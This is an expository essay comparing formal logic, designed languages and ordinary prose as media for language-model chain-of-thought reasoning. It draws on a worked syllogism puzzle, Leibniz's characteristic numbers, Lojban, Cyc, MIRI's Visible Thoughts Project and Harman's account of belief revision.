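# Formal Logic, Designed Languages or Ordinary Prose as the Medium of Language-Model Reasoning

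## Three ways to write out reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question at once, but on hard problems it does better if it writes some intermediate steps first. Researchers call these steps a *chain of thought*. In most current models they are ordinary prose that reads like a person thinking aloud, trying an idea, doubting it and going back. A model could instead write them in a logical notation, in which a machine can check every line, or in a language designed to make thought clearer or more compact. Researchers disagree about whether models would reason better in one of these, and about whether "better" should mean more right answers or steps that somebody else can verify.

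### How a model comes to write its steps

A language model processes text as tokens, each about the size of a short word. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, take the user's view and treat the model as a black box that predicts next tokens, which is enough for most purposes here.

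Each round of prediction runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much sequential calculation it can do. Writing out steps gets around this limit. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can condition its next step on a partial result it has written down, and can continue for as many steps as the problem needs. The paper's definition of written-out reasoning includes symbols and tool-use logs as well as sentences, so this argument for writing steps down does not by itself favor any one medium.

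*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the whole text into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. A reasoning trace is the chain of thought a model writes on one occasion for one query. The simplest way to get one is to show the model an example in the prompt. Beiser and colleagues give the example that each cat is a carnivore and Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore.

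Unlike an example in the prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers from which it computes its probabilities (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Two kinds of fine-tuning matter for the medium of reasoning.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate worked examples. For each token in an example, training raises the probability that the model assigns to that token given the ones before it, by lowering the sum of −log p(token | everything before it) over the example. The model learns to write in the medium of its examples, whether they are chatty solutions or numbered proofs, and it can write numbered proofs without having learned what makes a proof sound.

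*Reinforcement learning from checked answers* needs only problems whose answers a program can check, not worked solutions. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and the program rewards those that reach the correct answer. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used eight attempts per problem in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*. A common method scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts in eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, the right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. Because the score applies to the whole attempt, a bad step also becomes more probable when the attempt ends with the right answer.

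The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers the longer training sequence that includes these methods. The sequence starts with instruction tuning, a form of imitation, then trains a reward model to estimate human preferences, and then applies reinforcement learning. When training uses checked answers, the program that checks them replaces the reward model.

The result is a *learned monologue*, prose that resembles a person deliberating. The model has learned to write it from text or from reward for right answers, and no fixed rules define what counts as a step.

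### One puzzle in three media

Zhang and colleagues illustrate a common error with this puzzle, which is slightly adapted here. Every manager has access. Every engineer has access. Alex is an engineer. Alex is not a manager. Does Alex have access?

The answer is yes, and a current model would rarely miss it. On ProverQA, a collection of longer puzzles of the same general type, Zhang and colleagues found even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, close to the ceiling. The puzzle is useful because everything in it is visible at once. Here is a learned monologue that goes wrong:

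> Okay, who has access? Managers do. Alex isn't a manager, so Alex doesn't have access. The answer is no.

And one that goes right:

> Okay, who has access? Managers do. Alex isn't a manager, so that rule doesn't apply. Wait, engineers have access too, and Alex is an engineer. So Alex has access.

The first "so" is valid in both versions, because someone who isn't a manager can't use the managers' route. The second "so" in the faulty version is invalid, because it goes from "not by that route" to "not at all", but English uses the same word for both steps. A reader will catch the error in five short sentences but can easily miss it in a trace of several thousand words, where it reads just like the valid steps around it.

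Logicians call the error *denying the antecedent*. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests it in this form: all B must C; A is not B; therefore A need not C. For example, first-year students must submit assignments, and Mia is not a first-year student, so Mia need not submit any. This doesn't follow, because second-year students may have to submit them too. GPT-4o, now an old model but the strongest of the five tested, did worst on this pattern.

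People make this mistake too. In *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, about 55% of people drew the inference from an abstract "if" sentence, while nearly everyone drew the sound inference from the "if" part to the "then" part. In ordinary talk, the habit is often sensible. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, told people that Mary had promised Paul 50 euros if he mowed the lawn, and that the lawn was still unmowed. In items like this, people took "if" to mean "only if" more than 88% of the time. Of the 25 models in the same study, twelve kept to the logician's reading and eight read every "if" as "only if", including in sentences where people often don't. So a model trained on human prose has had many chances to learn this step. The "only if" reading doesn't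 justify the step in the Alex puzzle, though, because if only managers had access, Alex the engineer would both have access and lack it.

In first-order logic, the standard notation for statements about all or some things, the correct solution looks like this:

```
1. ∀x (Manager(x) → Access(x))     premise
2. ∀x (Engineer(x) → Access(x))    premise
3. Engineer(alex)                  premise
4. ¬Manager(alex)                  premise
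5. Engineer(alex) → Access(alex)   universal elimination, from 2
6. Access(alex)                    implication elimination, from 5 and 3
```

The sign ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Universal elimination applies a statement about everything to one particular thing. Implication elimination derives B from "if A then B" and A. Zhang and colleagues give their models a list of rules that includes both names.

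In the same notation, the error starts with a valid line 5, Manager(alex) → Access(alex), which follows from line 1. Line 6 would then be ¬Access(alex), from lines 4 and 5, but no rule can be entered in its rule column. Implication elimination would need Manager(alex), which is false. The nearest other rule, *modus tollens*, goes from "if A then B" and not-B to not-A, so it would need ¬Access(alex), which is the conclusion itself. No sound rule fits, because "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. When Alex is not a manager, line 5 is true whether or not Alex has access. A program can reject line 6 by checking the form of the lines, without using the meaning of "manager".

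The third medium is a designed language. The step records in Zhang and colleagues' system have four fields: a label, the labels of the lines it depends on, a conclusion and a rule. Leave out the rule, write the conclusion in plain words, and the result is a small notation of the regular sort:

```
p1    manager > access
p2    engineer > access
p3    alex: engineer
p4    alex: not manager
s1    alex: access          by p2, p3
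ans   yes                   by s1
```

The faulty step would read `s1  alex: not access  by p1, p4`. The line shows that the step rests on p1 and p4, and that the writer never used p2 or p3. A reader who knows the fallacy will see it faster here than in the monologue, but nothing in this notation forbids the line. A designed language is only as strict as its designer made it, and many designers care more about brevity, or about giving each word one meaning, than about rules of inference. (The historical "philosophical languages" are ambitious examples of designed languages.) Restoring the rule field and fixing which rules count would turn this notation into formal logic with a different syntax.

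In formal logic, the error can go unnoticed in the *formalisation*, the translation from prose into formulas. Suppose the translator renders the first sentence as ∀x (Manager(x) ↔ Access(x)), "the managers and nobody else have access". Then ¬Access(alex) follows by valid steps. A program that checks those steps won't catch the mistake, because it is in line 1 and the program takes the premises as given. In this puzzle, the sentence about engineers would at least produce a contradiction that a program could find, but without that sentence the proof would look correct.

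Without the rule about engineers, whether Alex has access depends on which convention we choose. On an *open-world* reading, the answer is "unknown". On a *closed-world* reading, anything the premises fail to establish counts as false, so the answer is "no" and the tempting step is correct. Beiser and colleagues note that ProntoQA, a set of generated puzzles, assumes a closed world, while ProofWriter and FOLIO assume an open one, which is why a blind guess succeeds half the time on ProntoQA and about a third of the time on the other two. Whoever sets up the formal version has to pick a convention, which the monologue can leave unstated.

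### Three proposals

Someone who wants models to "reason in logic" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One proposal is for the model to reason directly in formal logic. Its trace would consist of lines like the six above, and the answer would come from them. This would make the reasoning easier to check, but the model may reason less well in logic because it was trained on far more prose. A fair test would have the same model solve the same problems in both media and compare the answers.

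Another proposal is to train the model on thousands of formal derivations but have it continue reasoning in English. The claim is only that it will then make fewer errors like "so Alex doesn't have access", not that its reasoning traces will be easier to verify. Testing this requires a comparison model given the same amount of extra training on something else.

In the last proposal, the model writes its monologue as usual, and a second process translates the monologue into formulas and passes them to a program. That program may be a *solver*, which decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test a conclusion, one gives the solver the premises and the denial of the conclusion. If these cannot all be true, the conclusion follows. The program may instead be a *proof assistant* such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step obeys its rules. Either way, the program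 checks the translation, so its result applies to the monologue only if the translation is accurate.

Real systems do not fit neatly into these categories. In the pipelines that Beiser and colleagues study, the model translates the *problem* into a formal language and a solver does all the deduction. This resembles the checking proposal, except that there is no prose reasoning to check, so a high score shows that the model translates well. Zhang and colleagues' models write free prose first and formal steps afterwards, which mixes reasoning in a formal medium with after-the-fact justification. They also receive the premises in both English and formulas, so they do not face the translation problem with the ↔ sign described in the previous section.

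### What can be good about a trace

The usual measure of a model's reasoning is whether its answer is right, but faulty reasoning can also produce right answers. Lee and Hockenmaier report that on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the rate of faulty traces with correct answers reached 51.8%. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 51 FOLIO problems before training it themselves. It gave the right answer 89% of the time, but only 64% of its formal steps followed from the lines they cited, and 39% also applied the rule they named. This count is strict, since a step that rests on a rejected step also fails. Even so, the gap between correct answers and valid steps is wide enough that accuracy alone cannot settle which medium is best.

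*Checkability* is how far someone other than the model can verify that each written step is correct. Nwadike and colleagues list the mechanical ways to check a step: redoing the arithmetic, testing the constraints, running the proof through a checker, and replaying the tool calls. A step can be correct and still hard to check. "Alex is technical staff, and technical staff would surely need access, so yes" reaches the right answer, and each clause leads to the next, but there is no procedure for checking whether "surely" holds.

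*Coherence* is how far the steps avoid contradiction, build on one another and lead to the stated answer. Lee and Hockenmaier use the word more narrowly, for whether earlier steps supply what a step needs. In their example, a trace adds 42 to 16 when no 42 has come up before. They also warn that judgments of coherence are partly subjective, since annotators disagree about which obvious steps a writer may skip. Formal notation does not guarantee coherence. A trace could derive Manager(alex) → Access(alex), then ¬Manager(alex) ∧ Engineer(alex) (the sign ∧ means "and"), and then answer "yes". A checker would accept both lines, even though neither leads to the answer.

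*Faithfulness* is how far the written steps reflect what produced the answer inside the model. The literature also uses the word for agreement between a text and its source, which Lee and Hockenmaier treat separately. Nwadike and colleagues offer a simple test, which is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. Suppose we replace Engineer(alex) with Accountant(alex) in the flawless six-line proof and let the model finish. If the answer is still "yes", it probably didn't depend on the proof, and the model may have answered "yes" because most puzzles of this shape have that answer. The faulty monologue could do better on the same test. If changing "isn't a manager" to "is a manager" flips the answer from no to yes, the model did use the faulty step. The monologue would then be faithful but wrong, and more useful than the flawless proof to anyone trying to find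 out why the model failed.

*Transfer* is improvement on tasks or in a medium that the training did not contain. It is a property of a course of training, so a single trace can't show it. A model might learn to write flawless derivations like Alex's, with every line checkable and used, and still write "so no access" when a user asks in plain English about a colleague's building pass. The formal exercises might instead reduce wrong answers in prose without making the monologues any easier to check.

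## The case for a designed language

Philosophers wanted a language designed for reasoning more than three centuries before anyone could train a language model on one. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), a German philosopher and mathematician, worked out the plan in the most detail. He argued that such a language would make mistakes visible on the page and let people settle disagreements by calculation, and people still give both reasons today.

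### Leibniz's alphabet and his arithmetic

In *The True Method* (probably 1677), Leibniz attributed the reliability of mathematics to easy tests. For example, we can check that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105 by casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number until one digit is left. The two factors reduce to 3 and 5, their product 15 reduces to 6, and so does 612,105. This test uses only the written symbols, so nobody has to lay out 365 piles of 1,677 stones. Leibniz wrote that tests are expensive in physics, and that in metaphysics they are impossible, so people go on disagreeing. If symbols expressed all our thoughts as exactly as numerals express numbers, he argued, he could say "Let us calculate, sir" to anyone who doubted him, and we could test any argument with pen and ink.

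His claim was more qualified than the slogan. He held that calculation could derive only what the given information already determines, and that the information itself would have to come from experience. His model test is also weaker than it looks, since 612,150 passes it too.

The plan needed an alphabet, with one sign for each simple concept (one that cannot be broken down further), and a calculus, a set of rules for operating on the signs. *The Universal Language* (Couturat, 2012), a translated chapter of a 1901 study of Leibniz's logic, explains why prime numbers seemed the natural alphabet. Every whole number above 1 breaks into primes in exactly one way, and Leibniz thought that concepts break into simple concepts the same way. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, then man, a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6.

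"Every man is an animal" is true because the number for "animal", 2, divides the number for "man", 6. "Every animal is a man" is false because 6 does not divide 2. The method also works for chains of statements. If the number for "Greek" is 30, then 6 divides 30 and 2 divides 6, so 2 must divide 30, and arithmetic alone shows that every Greek is an animal.

### Why "no" needed a second number

Leibniz first had trouble with statements containing "some". According to Glashoff's reconstruction of the 1679 drafts in *On Leibniz' Characteristic Numbers*, Leibniz began by counting "some S is P" as true when either concept's number divides the other's. That rule fails for "some rational beings are animals", because man is both, but the numbers for the two concepts are 2 and 3, and neither divides the other. He then required only that the two numbers have a common multiple, such as 6 for 2 and 3,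 which is the number for something that falls under both concepts.

But any two numbers have a common multiple, so "some S is P" always comes out true. If man is 6 and stone is 35, for example, 210 is a multiple of both, which makes "some men are stones" true. "No S is P" denies "some S is P", so it always comes out false. This happens because multiplication can add attributes to a concept but cannot exclude any.

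Leibniz's solution was to give each concept two numbers with no common factor above 1. He wrote pious as +10 −3 and wise as +20 −21. The signs only tell the two numbers apart; nobody is meant to subtract. The rules are these:

- "Every S is P" is true when P's plus number divides S's plus number and P's minus number divides S's minus number.
- "No S is P" is true when the plus number of either concept shares a factor above 1 with the minus number of the other.
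- "Some S is P" is true when "no S is P" is false, and "some S is not P" is true when "every S is P" is false.

So "every wise person is pious" comes out true, since 10 divides 20 and 3 divides 21. The minus number can naturally be read as a list of what the concept excludes. But Weiss (2026), in *The Best of All Possible Leibnizian Completeness Theorems*, thinks Leibniz reached these rules by patching earlier ones, and finds the intuition behind the rules for "some" and "no" less clear than the one behind the rule for "every".

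The scheme can catch the mistake in the puzzle about Alex. Put in general terms, the faulty reasoning was: every manager has access; no engineer is a manager; therefore no engineer has access. To test an inference, Leibniz looked for numbers that make the premises true and the conclusion false. Here is one such set:

| Concept | Plus | Minus |
|---|---|---|
| has access | 2 | 1 |
| manager | 6 | 1 |
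| engineer | 2 | 3 |

Every manager has access, because 2 divides 6 and 1 divides 1. No engineer is a manager, because the engineer's 3 shares a factor with the manager's 6. Yet every engineer also has access, because 2 divides 2 and 1 divides 3, so the conclusion does not follow.

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz showed in 1951 that a syllogism, the two-premise argument of traditional logic, passes this arithmetic test exactly when it is valid. Weiss shows that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 are enough to detect every invalid one. Only nine ordered pairs of those numbers have no common factor greater than 1, and each of a syllogism's three terms takes one pair, so 729 trials are enough to decide whether it is valid. A person or a machine can run this calculus without understanding the words, as Leibniz wanted.

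Leibniz found no way to write "non-man" as a number pair. Swapping the two numbers doesn't work. If man is +6 −1 and animal is +2 −1, then non-man becomes +1 −6 and non-animal becomes +1 −2. Every man is an animal, so every non-animal should be a non-man, but that would require 6 to divide 2. Glashoff thinks this may be why Leibniz dropped the number pairs, though nobody knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* entry credits twentieth-century logicians with a solution. It also describes a separate algebra of concepts, without numbers, in which Leibniz did handle "not". That algebra comes very close to the one George Boole published in the nineteenth century.

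The alphabet fared much worse. Leibniz gave a few tiny examples and, Glashoff notes, never raised the question of how to assign numbers to concepts in general. The access puzzle shows why he made so much progress without an answer. Any numbers that fit are enough to refute an inference. The *true* numbers matter only when we want to know whether every man really is an animal, and then someone must first have analysed both concepts correctly.

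### Wilkins, Frege and Lojban

John Wilkins, an English bishop and one of the first secretaries of the Royal Society, published a complete vocabulary for a designed language in 1668. He sorted everything into forty classes and built each word from its place in the classification. In the example that Jorge Luis Borges made famous, *de* means an element, *deb* means fire (the first of the elements), and *deba* means a flame (a portion of fire). Someone who knows the classification can work out roughly what an unfamiliar word means.

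One can infer little from *deba* except that a flame belongs with fire and fire with the elements. The word gives a position in a table, and Wilkins supplied no rules for inferring one sentence from another. Leibniz admired the system and thought it the best then available, but he compared Wilkins's signs to those of the chemists and his own to algebra (Couturat, 2012, *The Universal Characteristic*). The chemists of his day had a sign for each substance that named it without showing what it was made of, and nobody could calculate with such signs.

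Gottlob Frege, the German logician, took up the other half of the plan in 1879 with his *Begriffsschrift*, or concept-script. It was the first notation to handle "every" and "some" inside complex sentences, and the formulas in the Alex puzzle that begin with ∀x descend from it. In *Leibniz's Project for Characteristica Universalis in Relation to the Early Analytic Philosophy*, Milkov quotes a passage where Frege says he wanted to express a content more precisely than words allow, not merely to calculate, and applies Leibniz's name for such a language to his own. But the concept-script provides only the logical words, so its users must supply others, such as "manager" and "access". Bertrand Russell later said much the same of his own logical notation, which had a syntax but no vocabulary.

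Lojban is an attempt to make a logical grammar speakable. Volunteers have developed it since 1987 from Loglan, a language that the sociologist James Cooke Brown began in the 1950s to test whether language shapes thought. A program can parse any Lojban sentence in exactly one way. Each verb-like word has numbered places, as a predicate does in logic. For example, *klama* relates someone who goes, a destination, a starting point, a route and a means of travel, in that order. Lojban also separates "if … then" (*ganai … gi*) from "if and only if" (*go … gi*), which English speakers run together. Someone who promises Paul 50 euros for mowing the lawn has to choose one of them, so Paul knows whether he might still be paid if he doesn't mow it. Paul can still reason badly in Lojban, because the parser checks only that his sentences are well formed, not whether one follows from another.

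### Does the language have to wait for the philosophy?

René Descartes raised the most serious objection in 1629, before Leibniz was born. The scholar Marin Mersenne had sent him a plan for a universal language. Descartes replied that such a language was possible if someone first listed the simple ideas from which people compose all their thoughts. With its help, he wrote, "peasants might judge the truth better than philosophers do today" (as translated in Eco's *Descartes and Mersenne*). But he never expected to see such a language. It depends on the true philosophy, and until we have that we don't know which ideas are simple. People who had the true philosophy might also need the language less.

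Leibniz kept a copy of the letter and wrote an answer on it. He conceded that the language depends on the true philosophy, but argued that the philosophy need not be complete. He thought we could start from first principles and improve the language as the sciences advance, and that the language would help them advance.

Chemistry suggests he was partly right. Couturat remarks that modern chemical formulas do what Leibniz asked, since they build the sign for a compound from the signs for its elements. Chemists wrote useful formulas long before they knew all the elements, though they had to correct some of them. John Dalton, for example, gave water one hydrogen atom instead of two. Such a correction is easy to make in a single science. In a language for everything, a better analysis of "man" would change its number from 6, and with it the number of every concept built on "man". Leibniz seems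 to have seen this difficulty. Couturat (2012) writes in *The Encyclopedia* that Leibniz tied the language to an encyclopedia of all human knowledge, which had to exist first to some extent or at least grow alongside it.

### Is any classification more than a choice?

Borges made fun of Wilkins's tables, which divide stones into common, moderate, precious, transparent and insoluble, place coal among the insoluble ones, and describe the whale as a viviparous, oblong fish. He concluded that every classification of the universe is arbitrary because we don't know what the universe is.

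This problem is most serious for Wilkins, because his words encode his classification. A speaker of his language who learned that whales are mammals would have to rename the whale. Leibniz has the problem too, even though he wanted signs that follow the real composition of ideas. If we define man as a featherless biped instead of a rational animal, "every man is rational" is no longer true by arithmetic, and we cannot calculate which definition to prefer.

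Frege and the designers of Lojban can reasonably reply that reasoning needs agreed definitions, not uniquely correct ones. Two people who agree that "manager" means anyone on a certain list can work out what follows from the access rules without settling what a manager ultimately is. But Frege's notation and Lojban add no knowledge. People can use them to work out what the rules imply, but not whether the rules are sensible or the list is up to date.

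### Why good notations stay local

A more recent objection is that no general-purpose designed language has been shown to help its users as much as specialized notations do. Arabic numerals made long division simple enough for schoolchildren, and programmers depend on regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. In *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages*, the essayist Gwern Branwen notes that no general-purpose designed language has been shown to protect its users from fallacies or biases, and tries to explain why.

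According to the theory of computation, any general programming language can express whatever any other can, given an interpreter of fixed length, but languages differ in what they express briefly. Regular expressions are handy because they give short codes to a few common text operations, though they make others long or impossible. Designers of such a notation must learn from work in the field which operations people need. In electromagnetism, the good notation came after the understanding. James Clerk Maxwell first published his theory in about twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside and others took years to reach the four that students learn.

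A powerful general language would therefore have to encode knowledge that helps nearly everywhere and that people don't pick up without the language. Gwern can think of candidates, such as the scientific method, but people seem to learn them well enough in English. More specific knowledge is useful only to specialists, who make up their own jargon, so specialized languages are powerful and general ones are weak.

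Leibniz's best example, his notation for calculus, fits this account well. He regarded it as a sample of the universal language, and Couturat agrees that it came out of the same search for good signs. The notation was very successful, but only in one part of mathematics.

There is little evidence about designed languages, however. Lojban has few fluent speakers, all of whom chose to learn it, and the evidence for or against E-Prime (English without the verb "to be") is no better. Theory also doesn't rule out a useful designed language. All languages are equally good only on average over every possible message, including random noise, and Gwern grants that real subjects have regularities a language can exploit. Rules of inference look like one such regularity, since they apply in every field. People don't learn them very well in English, as the 55% who denied the antecedent show. A notation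 that required writers to name the rule behind each step would encode something general that they lack, but whether it would help them needs to be tested.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, spent almost forty years on the nearest thing to a full-scale test. He started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense, which his staff wrote down by hand in CycL, a language based on formal logic. A typical entry, `(genls Tree-ThePlant Plant)`, means that every tree is a plant. (The long name distinguishes trees from tree diagrams.) Another entry records that plants eventually die, and from the two a program can conclude that trees die. By 2023 Cyc held tens of millions of such facts and rules.

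The builders met some of the philosophers' difficulties in practice. They could not keep so large a collection free of contradictions, so they divided it into "microtheories" that only had to be consistent internally. For example, vampires exist in the microtheory about Dracula but not elsewhere. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that inference is also far too slow in a logic expressive enough for anything we can say in English. Cyc therefore uses more than a thousand special-purpose reasoners, each with its own way of representing one kind of problem. It kept a general language as the common medium and got its speed from special ones, much as we would expect from Gwern's account.

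Lenat and Marcus proposed using Cyc to reject language models' false statements and to back up answers with a full chain of reasoning and a source for each premise. Cyc's entries, and the many further statements that follow from them, could also be turned into English and used as training text. Models could in turn suggest new entries for Cyc. Lenat died the year they made the proposal.

Critics read the history differently. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc a catastrophic failure in *The Master Algorithm* (2015), because its staff had to supply facts endlessly and it never became able to gather them itself. Yuxi Liu went through the project's archives and reached a similar verdict in a 2025 obituary for it. Marcus himself complained in 2015, with Ernest Davis, that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

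The critics have the stronger argument about writing common sense down by hand, especially now that language models have absorbed so much of it from ordinary text. But that was only the alphabet half of Leibniz's plan. We can learn little from Cyc's history about a model that already has the knowledge and adopts only a notation for its reasoning steps.

### The argument restated for language models

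In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the old argument directly to language models. They arrange representations in four levels. Level 0 is ordinary prose. Level 1 removes ambiguity, for instance with structured formats, and Level 2 adds logical constraints, as code and mathematics do. At Level 3, the language represents a whole domain. Their examples of Level 3 include Lean for proofs and a notation for planning problems, both specialised languages of the kind Gwern expects to work.

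Their central claim is that prose is a bottleneck. A model may contain the knowledge to solve a problem and still fail, because the wording activates the wrong knowledge or organises it badly. They call the pattern in which a model activates and organises its knowledge the model's *schema*. They also compare a numerical weather model, which contains something like 10¹⁴ bits of information, with a forecast in words, which contains about 10². This comparison proves less than it seems to, because forecasts are short to suit their readers. A forecaster could write out the temperature at every grid point in English sentences and lose nothing.

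Formally, let f be the ideal function from questions to answers, π the model, and L a language. Then L⁻¹πL translates the question into L, has the model answer in L, and translates the answer back. Designing a language means choosing L so that L⁻¹πL is as close as possible to f. Yang and colleagues assume that every L is an isomorphism, a one-to-one translation that is reversible without loss.

Prose is one of those languages. If the assumption holds, prose loses no information and cannot be a bottleneck in the sense of the weather example. It is still reasonable to make the weaker claim that a model uses the same information better in one form than in another. Roman numerals, for example, lose no information either, but long division is very hard in them. Leibniz used the same comparison when a friend told him that new notations only make the sciences harder.

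The assumption treats prose and designed languages alike, so it doesn't presuppose that either is better, but it does take correct translation for granted. As the Alex puzzle showed, a translator can pick the wrong convention or write ↔ where → was meant. A theory in which every translation is perfect leaves out the main drawback of moving away from prose. Yang and colleagues' experiment on logic circuits avoids this problem because a program writes every version of a question from the same circuit.

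They go on to derive a bound on the model's error:

(σ²min / 2) · SM(L) ≤ error ≤ (σ²max / 2) · SM(L)

SM(L), the "schema mismatch", measures how far the pattern that language L evokes in the model is from the pattern the task requires. The two σ² terms reflect how sensitive the answers are to such differences. The inequality does not include the four levels, and a model that learned mostly from prose could well have its smallest mismatch in prose. The inequality also covers only the language of the question and the answer. The theory has no term for the language of the steps in between, though a model can read a question in English, work in symbols and answer in English.

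## The case for ordinary prose

### The Visible Thoughts Project

In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, offered to pay people to write down their thoughts. MIRI wanted to test whether training language models to produce visible thoughts makes them easier to understand. The training might also make the models more capable, but that was not the goal.

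The material was interactive fiction, in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Authors were to write both parts and add what the dungeon master was thinking at each step. In the sample, the player's character has just arrived at a magical academy and hears a shout. The dungeon master notes that the shout came from Morven, a fire mage who has found a zombie. Another student, Lior, recognizes the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry that Morven is about to set something on fire. Lior voices this worry in the next line of the story.

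The thoughts had to help produce the story rather than explain it afterwards. MIRI hoped that an untrained reader could use them to predict what came next, and that changing a thought would change the story, which is much the same as the faithfulness test described earlier. The thoughts were in English with a little markup: round brackets for thoughts about the story as a story, square brackets for facts to remember, and braces for moments when the storyteller got stuck.

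The prizes were $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for a further hundred. A full run had about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, which MIRI thought would take a skilled author two months. By March 2023, MIRI was paying new authors $10 a step, about half what the first full runs earned per step. It stopped recruiting writers that October and closed the project in May 2024 with a notice that did not mention a trained model.

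By then there was a cheaper way to get visible reasoning, which didn't require buying 30 million words of annotated fiction. In 2022 researchers found that existing models would write out their steps if the prompt contained worked examples or just the words "Let's think step by step". OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning in o1 in 2024, as did DeepSeek in R1 in 2025. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had thought it plausible that visible thoughts would make models more capable, and they did. Whether they made models easier to understand is less clear, since current models also write some strange or unfaithful text.

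### Models have had most practice in prose

MIRI chose English partly because English paragraphs were among the things models produced best. Their training text contains far more arguments, objections and second thoughts in ordinary sentences than in logical notation. A model that reasons in prose can use what it learned from that text, whereas it would have to learn a new notation.

Experiments with human languages support this. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that controlling which language a model thinks in lowers its accuracy, and that the models often went back to English anyway. Since languages such as Spanish can express whatever English can, the most likely explanation is that the models had less training in them.

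But most published prose leaves out the thinking behind it. Authors remove their false starts before publishing, and a finished novel doesn't come with notes on what Lior knows, which is why MIRI was willing to pay for such notes. Reinforcement learning from checked answers fills this gap by rewarding intermediate text that leads to right answers, and it could do the same in another medium once a model can write in it. So models' greater practice with prose is a good reason to start from it, and may explain why prose beats symbols in some fine-tuning experiments, but it doesn't show that prose would still be ahead after equal practice. Models have also practised people's mistakes, such as denying the antecedent.

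### What logic cannot say briefly

Lior's worry would be awkward to write in first-order logic, which has no built-in way to express what somebody knows or fears. A logician can add operators for knowledge and fear, but must then supply rules for each. Phrases such as "this looks a bit like the last problem", "roughly" and "maybe try working backwards" are similarly awkward to formalize. A proof also has no place to record a suspicion that line 4 is wrong when the writer can't yet say why.

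Everyday judgment and textbook logic can disagree even about a word as simple as "or". *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2026) collects inferences on which they differ. From "You may have cake or fruit", people would conclude "You may have cake". In the standard logic of permission, this doesn't follow. There, "you may do it" means that you do it in at least one acceptable situation, so "You may have cake or fruit" is true even if the only acceptable situations are ones in which you have just fruit. People also reject the step from "You are obliged to tell the truth" to "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", which is valid in the same logic because whenever you tell the truth, you do one or the other.

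A logician can avoid the first problem by writing "you may have cake, *and* you may have fruit". That formula works, but somebody has to understand the English before choosing it. The advantage of prose is therefore that a model can start reasoning before it has settled exactly what every word means, not that prose can express things logic can't. However, the model may never settle the meaning, and then nobody can check the step, as with "technical staff would surely need access".

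Prose can also include formulas where they help, and reasoning models often switch to symbols for a few lines and then back to prose. A formal proof can include a hunch only as a comment, which the checker ignores.

### Harman on logic and belief

In *Logic and Reasoning*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) raised a more basic objection to treating reasoning as proof. Logic is about what follows from what, but reasoning, he argued, is how people change their beliefs, which includes dropping old ones as well as adding new ones.

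Suppose you believe that every engineer has access and that Alex is an engineer. It follows that Alex has access. Then you see that Alex's badge doesn't open the door. You can infer by logic that at least one of your assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Perhaps the rule has exceptions, Alex changed jobs last month, or the badge reader is broken. A proof only adds lines to fixed premises, but you can also drop a premise, as you probably should here.

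Harman suggests choosing the revision that changes your beliefs as little as possible while making them more coherent, which largely means explaining more. If everybody's badge failed this morning, a broken reader explains more than a new policy on engineers does. Sometimes there is no good choice yet, and then he thinks it can be rational to live with the contradiction and keep it from affecting your other beliefs.

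A solver can't do that unaided. It tests whether a conclusion follows by adding the conclusion's denial to the premises and checking for a contradiction. If the premises already contradict each other, every conclusion passes this test, even one unrelated to the premises.

Logic also provides no way to tell which conclusions are worth drawing. "Alex has access or it is raining" follows from "Alex has access", and so do infinitely many other useless sentences. Logic doesn't measure how far to trust a conclusion that rests on uncertain premises, either. If ten independent premises are each 95% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60%.

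This is a good argument for letting models retract what they have written, but it applies better to some tasks than to others. In the original Alex puzzle, as in many test problems, the premises are given and a model shouldn't drop any of them. Finding a fault in a program or diagnosing an illness is more like the case of the badge. Logicians have also developed formal theories of belief revision, though someone still has to specify which beliefs should be given up first. Harman himself saw some use for logic. He regarded inconsistency as an extreme kind of incoherence, so on his view a program that detects it is helpful even if it can't determine what to do next.

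Harman's later work also poses a problem for defenders of the monologue. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, Harman (2011) distinguishes the process of reasoning from its products, such as a written argument. He thought the process in people was mostly unconscious and adjusted many beliefs at once. If so, a monologue full of phrases like "wait, maybe not" is no closer to the real process than a page of formulas. This objection matters less for a language model than for a person, because the model's written steps feed into whatever it writes next.

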